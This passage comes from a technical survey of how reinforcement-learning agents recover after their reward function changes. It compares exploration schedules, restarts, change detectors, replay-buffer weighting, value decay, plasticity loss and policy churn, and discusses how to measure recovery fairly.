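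Vieira tested this on a 10 × 10 grid with four rooms, where the reward depends on how close the agent is to the center of the active room. The active room changes every 200 steps. The agent consistently returned to 80% of its peak reward rate in fewer steps than a Q-learning agent, but Vieira gives no recovery times for this experiment. The Q-learning agent's ε decayed from 0.3 towards 0.01 on a fixed schedule, so the baseline is as weak as MORPHIN's. The task also makes changes easy to detect, because an agent in the old room earns less on every step.

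### Reannealing on an outside signal

An agent can use a signal other than the reward, such as episode length, to decide when to explore again. *Reannealing of Decaying Exploration Based On Heuristic Measure in Deep Q-Network* describes a lunar lander that learned to keep hovering instead of landing. The method counts the episodes that reach the 1,000-step limit and halves the count whenever an episode ends earlier. When the count reaches 10, it resets ε to 1. A softmax agent would reset its temperature to the initial value.

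With these resets, the average return reached about 200, which corresponds to a smooth landing in the right place. It never reached that level without them at either of the two decay rates tested. The return fell steeply after each reset but usually recovered soon. These were individual training runs, and the reward function never changed, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about recovery from a reward change.

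An outside signal is useful when developers keep refitting a reward model. For example, the number of parcels a delivery robot delivers per day means the same thing before and after each refit, while the return may not. But the designer has to decide in advance what counts as being stuck, and a robot that delivers plenty of parcels by an outdated route would never trigger a reset.

### Restarting the values

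Restart methods reset the action values instead of changing ε. RestartQ-UCB, by Mao and colleagues, divides training into blocks of equal length and starts each block by setting every value to the highest return possible from that point. This repeats the exploration that optimistic starting values would otherwise encourage only once.

Block length depends on how much the environment changes. With five states, five actions, 10,000 episodes of five steps and a total variation of 10, the formula gives 20 blocks of 500 episodes.

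*Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the method for forgetting everything and for restarting on a schedule even when nothing has changed, and proposes three remedies.

A partial restart raises each learned value only by the most that the change could have added to it. Suppose the highest possible return is 5, an action's learned value is 0.5, and the largest possible reward changes at each step add up to 1. The restart then raises the value to 1.5 instead of 5. The agent still tries any action that might have become the best, but it wastes less time on the rest. In a task with an abrupt change, an agent that partially restarted when the change happened learned much faster than one that fully restarted. A partial restart could suit edited rewards well, since a designer who has both reward functions may be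 able to calculate a limit on the change.

An adaptive restart happens only when it seems likely to increase the agent's total reward over the remaining training time. The agent compares its total reward in three windows of equal length: its first window (when it was still learning), its best window and its latest window. If these totals are 40, 100 and 80, and m windows remain, the expected reward without a restart is 80m. With a restart, it is 40 for the window in which the agent learns again and 100 for each later window, or 40 + 100(m − 1) in total. Restarting is therefore better if more than three windows remain.

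A selective restart changes only the values along the route that led to a state where the agent's estimates have shifted.

Nonaka and colleagues tested these methods on small random tasks and on combination locks, where rewards are rare and exploration is difficult. They measured regret against the best policy for each episode:

| Method | Task | Reduction in regret compared with RestartQ-UCB |
|---|---|---|
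| Adaptive and partial restarts | Random tasks | 74% |
| Adaptive and partial restarts | Locks with abrupt changes | 45% |
| Selective restarts | Locks with abrupt changes | 91% |

Much of the gain on the random tasks came from avoiding needless restarts. The evidence comes from only five runs per setting, and partial restarts require knowing how much the environment can change. The selective method also used a different learning algorithm, and its regret began to build up after thousands of episodes. RestartQ-UCB worked best with its exploration bonus turned off, so the optimistic values alone were enough to make it explore.

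An agent that uses adaptive restarts can also restart unnecessarily. If every reward halves, the reward in the latest window falls from 100 to 50 and the agent restarts, although its policy is still the best one. Nonaka and colleagues recommend combining adaptive restarts with occasional scheduled ones.

### Improvements in actions the agent never takes

None of the monitors that rely on returns or prediction errors can detect an improvement in an action the agent never takes, because the improvement affects neither. The Page-Hinkley sum doesn't grow, and value-difference based exploration even decreases. With w = 0.25 and no further errors, an agent whose ε is 0.4 makes an average of only 1.6 more random draws in total. Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that their adaptive restarts would miss any change that doesn't lower the agent's rate of reward.

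Softmax has a similar limit. Suppose action A has an estimated value of 1 and B has 0.5, at T = 0.1. If A's reward falls to 0, the probability of choosing B rises after each try of A, from 0.7% to 1.8%, 4.3%, 9% and 17%, and passes 50% after the seventh. Softmax therefore explores more when the reward of its preferred action falls, without any threshold to set. If B's reward rises instead, the probability of choosing B stays at 0.7% until the agent happens to try it.

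Bandit researchers usually solve this by adding forced exploration to the detector. M-UCB, from *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (2018), tries every action equally often on a fixed share of steps and follows a UCB rule on the rest. It tests each action's rewards separately for a change and restarts when it finds one.

A learning rule designed for fixed rewards tries inferior actions too rarely to supply this data. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) points out that, over N steps, collecting the roughly ln N observations a detector needs can take time proportional to N. Forced exploration becomes unnecessary if the rule tries inferior actions about √(N ln N) times. Ignoring constants, that is about 3,700 times in a million steps, compared with 14 for a rule designed for fixed rewards.

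The two-action example gives a sense of what detection can still save. Suppose the agent explores at a constant ε, tests B's own rewards and acts at random for 30 steps after an alarm. With a change every 10,000 steps and the best ε in each case, the approximate losses are:

| Method | Loss per period |
|---|---|
| Known change, 30 random steps | 15 |
| Detector that needs one try of B | 215 |
| Detector that needs three tries of B | 360 |
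| Constant ε, no detector | 530 |
| Monitor of returns, no other exploration | 10,000 |

With a detector, the agent still needs either one or three tries at its slow rate of exploration, down from seven. Noisy rewards would raise that number.

The right amount of forced exploration normally depends on how many changes there will be. Li, Hsieh and Huang (2024), in *Diminishing Exploration*, reduce forced exploration over time without needing to know that number. In their simulations, detectors generally lost less reward with this scheme than with uniform exploration.

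*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) extends forced exploration to tasks with many states. At regular intervals, the agent runs a probing episode, taking only random actions. A detector tests the rewards and next states separately for each state and action. When it signals a change, the method resets the learner and the detector's records. The learner never trains on the probing data, so the method can work with almost any learning algorithm. The method doesn't need to know how often changes happen, but its guarantee holds only if they are far enough apart and the agent can reach the states where they occur.

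Gerogiannis and colleagues also checked an earlier method, MASTER, which looks for changes by testing whether the learner's losses exceed their theoretical limit. They calculated that in tasks with a table of values, this test can't trigger before 10¹⁹ episodes. They also found an error, which they believe can't be fixed, in the proof of MASTER's guarantee.

*Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) describes two cases in which a detector can work without forced exploration. If the rewards of all actions change at the same time, a change in the preferred action's reward shows that the others have changed too. If rewards can only fall, no neglected action can improve. Refitting a reward model guarantees neither condition, since it can raise a neglected action's score without changing the preferred action's score.

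## Replacing outdated value estimates

Exploration gives the agent experience of the new reward, but the agent's choices don't improve until that experience changes its value estimates. The estimates can stay outdated for a long time if the step size is too small, if the replay buffer still holds mostly old rewards, or if the neural network has become hard to retrain. In these cases, exploring more is an inefficient way to speed up recovery.

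### The weight of old observations

A plain average over a long history adapts slowly after a reward change. In the two-action example, where the reward for B rises from 0 to 2, an agent with ε = 0.1 will have tried B about 500 times in the 10,000 steps before the change. With a plain average, it needs 501 more tries before its estimate for B exceeds its estimate for A. That takes about 10,000 steps, compared with 140 for an agent that uses a constant step size of 0.1, although both agents explore equally often.

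Larger step sizes also make the estimates noisier. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1, a constant step size α leaves a typical error of √(α/(2 − α)) in the estimate:

| Step size | Observations of 0 needed to go from 1 to 0.5 or below | Typical error from noise |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, after 10,000 observations | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.58 |

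With a step size of 0.5, the agent would often prefer the worse of two actions whose average rewards differ by 0.5. One compromise is MORPHIN's rule, which raises the step size only after large errors.

### Old rewards in the replay buffer

Once most replay buffers are full, each new transition replaces the oldest one. If a buffer of one million transitions is full when the reward changes, 90% of its contents still carry the old reward after 100,000 new steps.

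Suppose the reward for A has fallen from 1 to 0 and the agent keeps taking A as often as before. After those 100,000 steps, the average learning target for A is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. A network that minimizes the squared error over the buffer settles at that average, so a higher learning rate only gets it to the wrong value sooner. If B is worth 0.5, the agent takes 500,000 steps to switch to B, whereas without a buffer it would switch after taking A seven times.

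Off-policy learning can use data collected under an old policy, but it doesn't correct rewards recorded under an old reward function. *GB-DQN* (2025), which adapts the deep Q-network to changing tasks, uses one buffer for transitions from before and after a change and samples the recent ones more often.

An improved action that the agent used to avoid has the same problem. In the two-action example, the buffer holds about 50,000 old tries of B with a reward of 0. If the network always fits the average of the buffer, B overtakes A after the following number of steps:

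| Exploration after the change | Without a buffer | With a full buffer of one million |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 140 | 500,000 |
| Softmax, T = 0.34 | 52 | about 230,000 |
| Entirely random | 14 | about 91,000 |

Softmax again recovers faster than epsilon-greedy because it tries B more often as B's estimate rises, which adds new rewards to the buffer. But even an agent that acts entirely at random needs 91,000 steps to recover, whereas 30 random steps were almost always enough in the previous section. The random agent loses about 45,000 units of reward while recovering.

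A buffer of 10,000 transitions would cut the epsilon-greedy wait from 500,000 steps to 5,000, but small buffers also lose data that is still correct. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) studies this trade-off in agents that learn a model of their environment. In the test, one exit gave a reward of 4 and another gave 2. The first exit's reward then fell to 1, and the agent trained only in the area around it. With a large buffer, the old rewards of 4 kept the model wrong. If the model learns the average, more than two-thirds of the stored visits to that exit must be new before its predicted reward falls below 2. With a small buffer, the new data replaced everything the agent had stored about the rest of the environment.

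One method deletes the oldest stored transitions only from states close to the one the agent has just visited. This substantially improved adaptation, but the agent first has to learn which states are close together. The method also ignores which action a stored transition contains. In an agent that learns action values, frequent tries of one action could therefore displace the few stored tries of another action from the same state.

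A designer who knows the new reward function can avoid these compromises by relabelling the stored transitions, that is, recomputing their rewards.

### Giving recent transitions more weight

Prioritized replay samples transitions more often when their error is large. This may help just after the reward function changes, because the estimates don't yet match the new rewards. Once the estimates have adapted, transitions stored with the old rewards produce the large errors, so replay samples this outdated data more often.

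Suppose the reward for A has fallen from 1 to 0 and the agent samples in proportion to the size of the error, without correcting for the uneven sampling. When 90% of the data is old, the estimate settles at 0.75 instead of 0.9, which is closer to the new reward. When only 10% is old, it settles at 0.25 instead of 0.1, so prioritization slows the recovery.

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments*, tested prioritized replay with Soft Actor-Critic on a simulated running robot. They changed the friction and joint damping halfway through training and measured the average reward over the next 100,000 steps. Prioritized replay averaged about 11,800 without a change, 10,300 after a mild change and 5,200 after an extreme one. The best of the other existing replay rules averaged 8,000 after the extreme change.

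The paper's own method scored 9,900. It favors old transitions whose estimated values have hardly changed. It detects changes by comparing recent reward sequences, so it would miss an improvement in an action the agent never takes. The experiment changed the dynamics, not the reward function.

A simpler approach is to sample transitions by age. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity*, give each transition the weight 1 − age/H, where H is a number of steps, with a chosen minimum. With H = 200,000 and a minimum of zero, transitions from the latest 100,000 steps make up 75% of the samples from the million-transition buffer instead of 10%. The epsilon-greedy agent in the two-action example then switches to B after about 59,000 steps instead of 500,000. But the agent ignores everything older than 200,000 steps, including correct data about places it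 rarely visits.

Wu and colleagues found that age weighting improved Double DQN on three Atari games and that favoring old transitions instead made a walking robot learn worse. The reward functions in these tasks didn't change, so the experiments don't test recovery directly.

In *Reward Inflation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) multiply each new reward by a slowly growing factor before storing it. This gives recent transitions more influence on the network without changing how the agent samples them. Across 30 Atari games, the method improved DQN's performance by 11.5%.

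Scaling up newer rewards would do little after an abrupt reward change. If the scaling factor grows by 2% every 100,000 steps, the newest reward in a buffer of one million steps counts only 22% more than an equal reward from the oldest step. Scaling also has no effect on a reward that has fallen to zero.

Like any increase in the scale of the rewards, inflation also makes softmax greedier. After 10 million steps at this rate, the rewards and the action gaps are about seven times as large. At T = 0.1, an action with an initial gap of 0.2 is at first chosen 14% as often as the action with the highest estimated value. After those 10 million steps, it is chosen about once for every two million times that the highest-valued action is chosen. To prevent this, the designer would have to raise the temperature at the same rate as the rewards.

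### Space-sampled Value Decay

Weighting recent data can't correct the value of a state the agent no longer visits. Störck and colleagues address this with Space-sampled Value Decay (SsVD). After each ordinary Q-learning update, the agent draws a state s′ at random from all possible states, visited or not, and moves the value of every action there towards a baseline b:

Q(s′, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s′, a) + η b

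The forgetting rate η (eta) is between 0 and 1. The idea comes from models of how rodents learn in changing conditions, in which the values of untried actions fade. In a deep Q-network, SsVD adds a term to the loss that pulls the network's outputs for the sampled states towards b. This term doesn't require rewards for those states, so the agent doesn't have to visit them.

Without forgetting, the error in a value the agent hasn't updated for τ steps is at most e₀ + Δτ, as before, where e₀ is the original error and Δ is the most the correct value Q* can change per step. If SsVD adjusts that value at every step, the bound becomes:

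(1 − (1 − η)^τ) |Q* − b| + (1 − η)^τ (e₀ + Δτ)

The first term reflects how wrong the baseline is, and the second how wrong the old estimate could be by now. As τ grows, the weight shifts from the second term to the first. If the baseline is off by 1, the old estimate was off by 0.2 and Δ is 0.001, the baseline's possible error is smaller after 800 steps without an update. Before that, keeping the old estimate is better. The designer rarely knows these numbers, so Störck and colleagues use a small η as a compromise.

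A neutral baseline removes inflated values but doesn't lead the agent to an action whose reward has improved. With b = 0 in the two-action example, the estimate for B stays at 0, so a greedy agent never tries it. With b = 2 and η = 0.01, the estimate for B rises towards 2 and passes the estimate for A after about 80 steps, so even a greedy agent tries B.

If B had not improved, its reward of 0 would lower its estimate again, but SsVD would keep raising it. The agent would then spend about 8% of its steps on B indefinitely, compared with 5% under epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1. An optimistic baseline therefore makes the agent explore permanently, and the designer still has to decide how much it should explore.

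Störck and colleagues also tested optimistic baselines on DeepSea, a grid where the reward is fixed and only one sequence of N left or right moves reaches it. The agent reliably solved it up to N = 50, where random moves would need around 10¹⁵ episodes. But the optimism faded during training, so much less would have remained if the reward had changed later.

### Results on six changing tasks

Störck and colleagues added SsVD to DQN on four tasks and to Soft Actor-Critic on two. They compared it with the unmodified agents, PPO, periodic resets of the network and a penalty that pulls the network's weights towards their initial values. The penalty comes from *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023). The table gives average returns over the whole of training, from ten runs with different random seeds:

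| Task | What changes | Unmodified | SsVD | Initial-weight penalty | Resets | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Force | 98.9 | 394.3 | 108.3 | 213.8 | 475.5 |
| MountainCar | Engine power | −187.3 | −177.3 | −171.9 | −187.3 | −147.8 |
| InvertedPendulum | Cart mass | 945.0 | 984.1 | 901.1 | 911.0 | 860.1 |
| Lander, discrete actions | Rewarded pad | −280.6 | 14.3 | 6.2 | 1.8 | 24.1 |
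| Lander, continuous actions | Rewarded pad | −25.7 | −0.3 | 1.5 | −4.1 | −0.2 |
| ChooseBox | Sign of the reward | 0.7 | 1.6 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

SsVD improved on the unmodified agent in every task. PPO did better than SsVD on CartPole, MountainCar and the discrete lander, and the initial-weight penalty did better than SsVD on MountainCar and slightly better on the continuous lander. SsVD's average rank was 2.0 and PPO's was 2.3, but the difference was not statistically significant.

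On the discrete lander, the SsVD agent did far better than DQN with the same epsilon schedule, so the schedule can't fully explain DQN's failure. Wrong value estimates probably account for much of the difference.

The replay buffer may explain the low scores on ChooseBox. It held one million transitions, while the reward changed sign every 500,000 steps. After the first flip, transitions with the current reward never made up more than half of the buffer. By the second flip, the two versions of the reward had equal shares, which they kept until the end of training. With equal shares, the positive and negative rewards for picking up a box average to zero if the agent picks it up equally often under both versions.

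The replay buffer can't be the only difficulty, since PPO doesn't have one and also scored close to zero. SsVD had a baseline of 5 on this task, which would make a box look worth picking up again after the agent had learned to avoid it. Its lead may therefore come from extra exploration as much as from forgetting.

SsVD also needs a way to generate realistic states. The researchers could directly produce the 2,016 possible arrangements of ChooseBox, but there is no equally simple way to sample realistic camera images.

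### Loss of plasticity

A table of values responds to a new target in the same way however long the agent has trained, but a neural network may not. Researchers call a network's declining ability to fit new targets loss of plasticity. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measure plasticity by giving the network an artificial task. They add a random offset between −1 and 1 to each of its current outputs, train it to produce the shifted outputs and calculate:

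plasticity = (loss before training − loss after training) / loss before training

The number of training steps is always the same. The loss starts at about 0.5, so a network that reduces it to 0.1 has a plasticity of 0.8, and one that reduces it only to 0.4 has a plasticity of 0.2.

*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reported that two value-based agents, DQN and its extension Rainbow, performed poorly when tasks kept changing. Only a tiny fraction of the network's units still produced a nonzero output. A different activation function reduced the loss of plasticity but didn't help the agent reuse what it had learned.

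Juliani and Ash (2024) found in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* that on-policy agents lose plasticity too. Several remedies from other settings failed in the on-policy setting, and some were worse than doing nothing. PPO can therefore lose plasticity even though it doesn't keep old transitions.

In *Stagnant Neuron*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which only the reward changed. Two agents each chose an action, and a payoff table determined their shared reward. The agents used QMIX, which combines their separate action values through a neural network. They learned five payoff tables in turn and then returned to the first.

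When the agents returned to an earlier task, the error in their value estimates leveled off well above its level the first time. The network's weights had grown large, and its gradients, which determine how much training changes the weights, were close to zero. Across the experiments, networks that had trained on a series of tasks did worse on a familiar one than newly initialized networks with the same amount of training.

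Liu and colleagues traced this to neurons whose updates are very small relative to their weights. When they deliberately created more such neurons, the error increased. They repair the network by adding a new trainable neuron beside each one and cancelling the new neuron's initial output, so the agent's values don't immediately change. These results come from groups of cooperating agents, and the affected neurons were mostly in the part of the network that combines the agents' values, so a single DQN agent may be less affected.

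### Resetting the network

The bluntest remedy is to reinitialize the network periodically but keep the replay buffer, so the agent can relearn from it. Bordne and Biedenkapp did this every 200,000 steps with Soft Actor-Critic on three robot control tasks with noisy observations and a fixed reward function. Resets improved final performance on the two harder tasks, and their advantage grew with the noise. Plasticity fell most early in training. In the hardest settings, though, the main problem was value estimates that grew out of control, rather than a gradual loss of plasticity.

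Resetting the network after a reward change can restore its ability to learn, but old transitions in the buffer can then teach it the old reward again. In the example above, a new network also settles at 0.9 if 90% of the buffer is old. This may be why resets scored only 0.4 on ChooseBox, while plain DQN scored 0.7. A designer who resets the network after a known reward change should also relabel or discard the old transitions.

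Resetting the network usually restarts exploration under softmax but not under epsilon-greedy. A new network typically gives all actions similar values, so softmax chooses among them almost evenly. With a value gap of 0.01 and a temperature of T = 0.1, for example, it chooses the lower-valued of two actions about 90% as often as the other. Epsilon-greedy still takes whichever action happens to rank first with probability at least 1 − ε, so Störck and colleagues also restarted DQN's epsilon schedule after each reset.

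Performance drops after every reset until the network has relearned. *AltNet* (2025) points out that these drops make standard resets impractical for real-world use, and that such resets fail when the agent replays little past experience. It proposes alternating between networks to avoid the drops.

### Policy churn

In deep Q-networks, the highest-valued action in a state also changes far more often than designers expect. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often a single network update changes that action. On 15 Atari games, it changed in about 9% of states per update for Double DQN and 6% for a larger agent called R2D2. Over the ten million updates of a typical training run, that is around a million changes per state. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states,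 the median answer was 1,000.

Churn happens because each update to a deep network affects the values of all states and actions, including those outside the training batch. Noise in the updates then pushes one action's value above another's. In experiments, replacing the deep network with a linear one sharply reduced churn, and widening the gaps between action values also reduced it.

To see whether churn helps exploration, Schaul and colleagues compared four versions of Double DQN. The standard version used ε = 0.01. Setting ε to zero after the first 2% of training often made little difference. Choosing actions with an older copy of the network, which reduced churn, sometimes lowered performance. Performance collapsed in most games when they made both changes. They concluded that ε matters much less than researchers had assumed, because churn already provides much of the exploration.

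These results don't show that ε can be set to zero when the reward may change, because all the games had fixed rewards. Schaul and colleagues expect churn to favor actions whose estimated values are close to the best. A small error can reverse the order of two actions valued at 1.00 and 0.99, but it would take an error of 1 to make B look better than A in the two-action example. Like softmax at a low temperature, churn is therefore likely to find improvements among actions that used to look nearly as good as the best, and to miss them among actions that used to look bad.

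Churn may increase when the preferred action gets worse, because the unexpected rewards cause larger updates. An improvement in an untried action does not increase churn in this way.

Churn also affects softmax less than epsilon-greedy. If two actions have estimated values of 1.00 and 0.99 and the estimates swap, an epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 goes from taking the first action 95% of the time to 5%. A softmax agent with T = 0.1 goes from 52.5% to 47.5%. Matching the two rules by ε and T alone therefore understates how much a deep epsilon-greedy agent explores among nearly equal actions.

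*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) reports that reducing churn in values and policies improved learning, so more churn is not always better. A designer who reduces churn should check that the agent still explores enough.

### Finding out why an agent hasn't recovered

To find the cause of a failed recovery, a designer needs three numbers for the action that should now be best: how often the agent has tried it since the change, its average reward in the buffer, and its current estimated value. In the two-action example, 100,000 steps after the change, a full buffer of one million could give these readings:

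| Tries of B since the change | Average reward for B in the buffer | Estimated value of B | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | The agent isn't trying B |
| 5,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Old data outweighs the new |
| 5,000 | 0.2 | 0 | The network isn't learning from the buffer |

In the first case, the agent needs to explore more, for example with a higher softmax temperature. In the second, the network is fitting its data correctly, so resetting it or raising the learning rate won't help. The designer has to relabel or delete old transitions, or sample recent ones more often.

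For the third case, the designer can run another test by training a copy of the network and a newly initialized network on the new transitions alone, for the same number of updates. If only the newly initialized network learns that B is worth 2, the copy has probably lost plasticity. If neither network learns this, the learning rate may be too low, or the inputs may not contain the information the network needs. If both do, the problem is in how the live agent samples or combines its data.

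An agent's estimate can also barely move without a buffer if its step size is too small. With a plain average over 500 old tries of B, for example, 50 new tries raise the estimate only to about 0.18. The designer can calculate the expected estimate from the step size and compare it with the actual one.

When rewards come many steps later, the designer should compare the estimate with the full learning target, which includes the value of the next state, instead of with the reward alone. If the estimate matches the target but both are wrong, the outdated value is at a later state, and the designer should repeat the check at the next state. In a deep network, the designer should also average the readings over many updates, because churn can change the highest-valued action from one update to the next.

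## Measuring recovery

A designer who compares two exploration rules has to decide what counts as recovery, how long to run the test and how to treat runs that never recover, and any of these choices can change which rule performs better.

### Four measures

Let J_k be the agent's performance k steps after the change, such as its average reward per step, and let J* be the best performance possible. Both refer to the new reward function. In a small simulator the designer can calculate J*. In a larger task, the best result from long training on the new reward can stand in for it, though the true optimum may be higher. Over a window of N steps after the change, the four measures are:

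depth of the drop = J* − lowest J_k

recovery time = smallest k for which the average of J_k, …, J_(k+w−1) is at least ρJ*

cumulative loss = Σ_k (J* − J_k)

final performance = average of J_k over the last m steps

Here ρ (rho) is the target share, such as 0.9, and w is a smoothing window, so that one lucky episode doesn't count as recovery. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) defines recovery time this way and calls the cumulative loss "dynamic regret". The area under the learning curve is NJ* minus the cumulative loss, so both measures give the same ranking of agents over the same period.

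A measure of recovery should compare the agent's performance with the new optimum, not with its performance before the change. In the two-action example, where the reward for B rises from 0 to 2 and A stays at 1, the average reward per step of an agent with ε = 0.1 rises from 0.95 to 1.05 when the change happens, although it could be getting 2. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, measure the time until performance returns to its level before the change. By that definition, this agent recovers at once, and if the best possible reward had halved, no agent could recover.

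Defining recovery as reaching a percentage of the best possible return doesn't work when returns are negative. In the cliff walk, the best return is −13, and 90% of that is −11.7, which no policy can reach. The usual remedy is to rescale performance so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 1.

Some tasks also need a safety condition. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of requiring service quality above 0.85 and a violation rate below 1%.

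### How the measures can disagree

Two epsilon-greedy agents in the two-action example, with a step size of 0.1, have these average results:

| Measure | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the drop | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| Time until the agent switches to B | 140 steps | 1,400 steps |
| Cumulative loss over 10,000 steps | 626 | 1,436 |
| Cumulative loss over 100,000 steps | 5,126 | 1,886 |
| Final performance | 1.95 | 1.995 |

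The first agent recovers ten times faster, but the second eventually earns more reward per step. Which agent loses less reward overall depends on the length of the measurement window, so the window should be about as long as the expected time between changes in the reward function.

*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) compares DQN with Disco103, a learning rule found by automated search. The comparison used Catch, a small game in which a paddle catches a falling ball, and the rewarded position moved halfway through training. When Luo emptied DQN's replay buffer at that moment, DQN's area under the curve was 0.09 larger than Disco103's, on a scale where 1 is the best possible. But only 14 of DQN's 18 runs reached a score of 0.8, while all 18 Disco103 runs did. DQN probably improved quickly and then leveled off close to that threshold.

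Relative measures can also make the better-performing agent look worse. Wang and colleagues report the share of the area under the curve that an agent loses compared with a run in which nothing changes. On a simple navigation task with abrupt changes, Soft Actor-Critic with their exploration schedule lost 22% and soft Q-learning lost 17%. Soft Actor-Critic still had the larger area, 0.88 against 0.75. It lost a bigger share because it did so much better when nothing changed.

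### Exploration on or off

Scoring the agent with exploration on measures the reward it earns while it continues to learn, so this score suits an agent that will keep exploring in use. If the designer plans to freeze the agent, the better choice is to score its greedy policy, which measures what it would earn with exploration switched off.

This choice can change which agent scores better. If the designer scores only the greedy policies of the two agents above, neither agent loses any reward after switching to B, so their cumulative losses are 140 and 1,400 in both windows. The agent with ε = 0.1 then has the lower loss over 100,000 steps as well, because the score leaves out the reward it loses through random actions.

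If recovery is measured with exploration on, a strict target may be impossible to reach. The same agent never averages more than 1.95, so it can't recover to 99% of the optimum however well it has learned. Measuring the greedy policy instead counts softmax as recovered early. In the matched two-action calculation, softmax's greedy policy switches to B after 52 steps, when the agent takes B only 53% of the time.

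The agent shouldn't learn from test episodes, and these episodes should be short if the environment is still changing. In *The Cell Must Go On*, Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues (2026) froze policies partway through training on a continually changing game. The frozen policies' performance collapsed over time in the harder settings.

### Matching the rules

The designer has to match the two rules on something other than their values of ε and T, such as the share of steps on which the agent takes an action that doesn't look best, or the reward it loses by exploring before the change. These two measures are equivalent when there are only two actions, but they can differ a lot when there are more.

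In the earlier example of the delivery robot's four routes, softmax at T = 0.2 and epsilon-greedy at ε = 0.4 take inferior routes equally often. But softmax loses only 0.077 per trip, while epsilon-greedy loses 0.18. To match the loss, ε has to fall to 0.17:

| Route that becomes the best | Wait for first try, softmax | Epsilon-greedy, equal rate | Epsilon-greedy, equal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old second choice | 4 trips | 10 trips | 23 trips |
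| Old third choice | 29 | 10 | 23 |
| Old last choice | 211 | 10 | 23 |

When epsilon-greedy and softmax explore at the same rate, softmax takes three times as long to try the action that ranked third before the reward function changed. If they are instead tuned to lose the same amount of reward to exploration, both take almost the same time. Matching on loss is usually more useful, since it shows which rule recovers faster for a given loss of reward.

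The third option is to tune each rule and compare the best settings. Both rules then need the same number of settings and runs per setting, and the same criterion. If the best setting lies at the end of the tested range, the range was probably too narrow. The designer should also rerun the best settings with new random seeds, because if ten settings are equally good, the one that looks best scores about 1.5 standard errors above its true average by luck.

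Everything else about the agents has to match too, including the replay buffer. In another of Luo's tests, the effects of the actions reversed halfway through training. With a buffer of 100,000 transitions, DQN trailed Disco103 by 0.52 in area under the curve. DQN led by 0.09 with a buffer of 28,672, the same size as Disco103's, and by 0.32 with a buffer emptied at the change. With the smaller buffer, DQN took about 31,000 steps on average to reach a score of 0.8, shortly after the last old transitions would have left the buffer. Different buffers could distort a comparison of exploration rules in the same way.

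### Baselines

Evaluations of any method that adjusts exploration should include a baseline with constant ε, tuned with equal care. Without this baseline, which MORPHIN's comparison lacks, the result may show only that some exploration is better than almost none.

A second baseline is an agent trained from scratch on the new reward, starting at the moment of the change. If this agent overtakes the experienced one, the old values are hindering learning more than helping it, and a reset would be better. Relearning tests also use a fresh agent, but to check the reward itself.

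It also helps to turn exploration off in some runs when the reward function changes. If those agents recover just as well, the change didn't require exploration and can't be used to tell which rule explores better. Runs with a fixed reward function show how much reward each rule loses by exploring.

### Testing several types of change

A test in which rewards only fall overstates how well softmax recovers at a low temperature. If the reward for A falls from 1 to 0 and B stays at 0.5, softmax at T = 0.1 loses about 50 units of reward over the next 10,000 steps. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 loses about 250, because it keeps taking A on 5% of its steps. In the two-action example, where B improves instead, epsilon-greedy loses about 630 over the same number of steps. In 64% of runs, the softmax agent never tries B in that time and loses the full 10,000.

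A fair test includes a fall in the reward for the preferred action, a rise for an action that used to look nearly as good, and a rise for one that used to look bad. The timing of these changes also matters. *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests abrupt and gradual reward shifts at two intervals each and reports a significant gain over plain PPO for abrupt shifts a million steps apart.

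Tests of a method that preserves old values or data should also bring back an earlier reward function. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* recommends pairing a case where old information is harmful with one where it becomes useful again. With only the first case, a method that forgets everything may look ideal. The survey also separates announced changes from hidden ones. An agent that resets its exploration when the designer signals a change has an advantage over one that has to detect the change, so comparing the two directly is a poor test of their exploration rules.

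### Runs that never recover

Suppose five runs take 100, 150, 200, more than 300 and more than 300 steps to recover, in a window of 300. A second agent takes 180, 190, 210, 220 and 240:

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that recovered | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Mean of the recovered runs | 150 | 208 |
| Median of all runs | 200 | 210 |
| Mean with unfinished runs counted as 300 | 210 | 208 |

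The mean of the recovered runs makes the first agent look much faster because it ignores the two failures. The median includes them, and it doesn't depend on how long they would have taken as long as more than half of the runs recover. It still favors the first agent slightly, so the designer should report the number of recovered runs beside it. Luo counts unfinished runs as the length of his window. Doing the same here, by counting them as 300, gives only a lower limit on the true mean.

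A survival curve shows all of this by plotting the share of runs that have not yet recovered at each step. For the first agent, it falls to 80% at step 100, 60% at step 150 and 40% at step 200, and then stays there.

If some runs stop early, for example because a computer crashed, the designer can use the Kaplan–Meier estimate:

S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), over all recovery times tᵢ up to t

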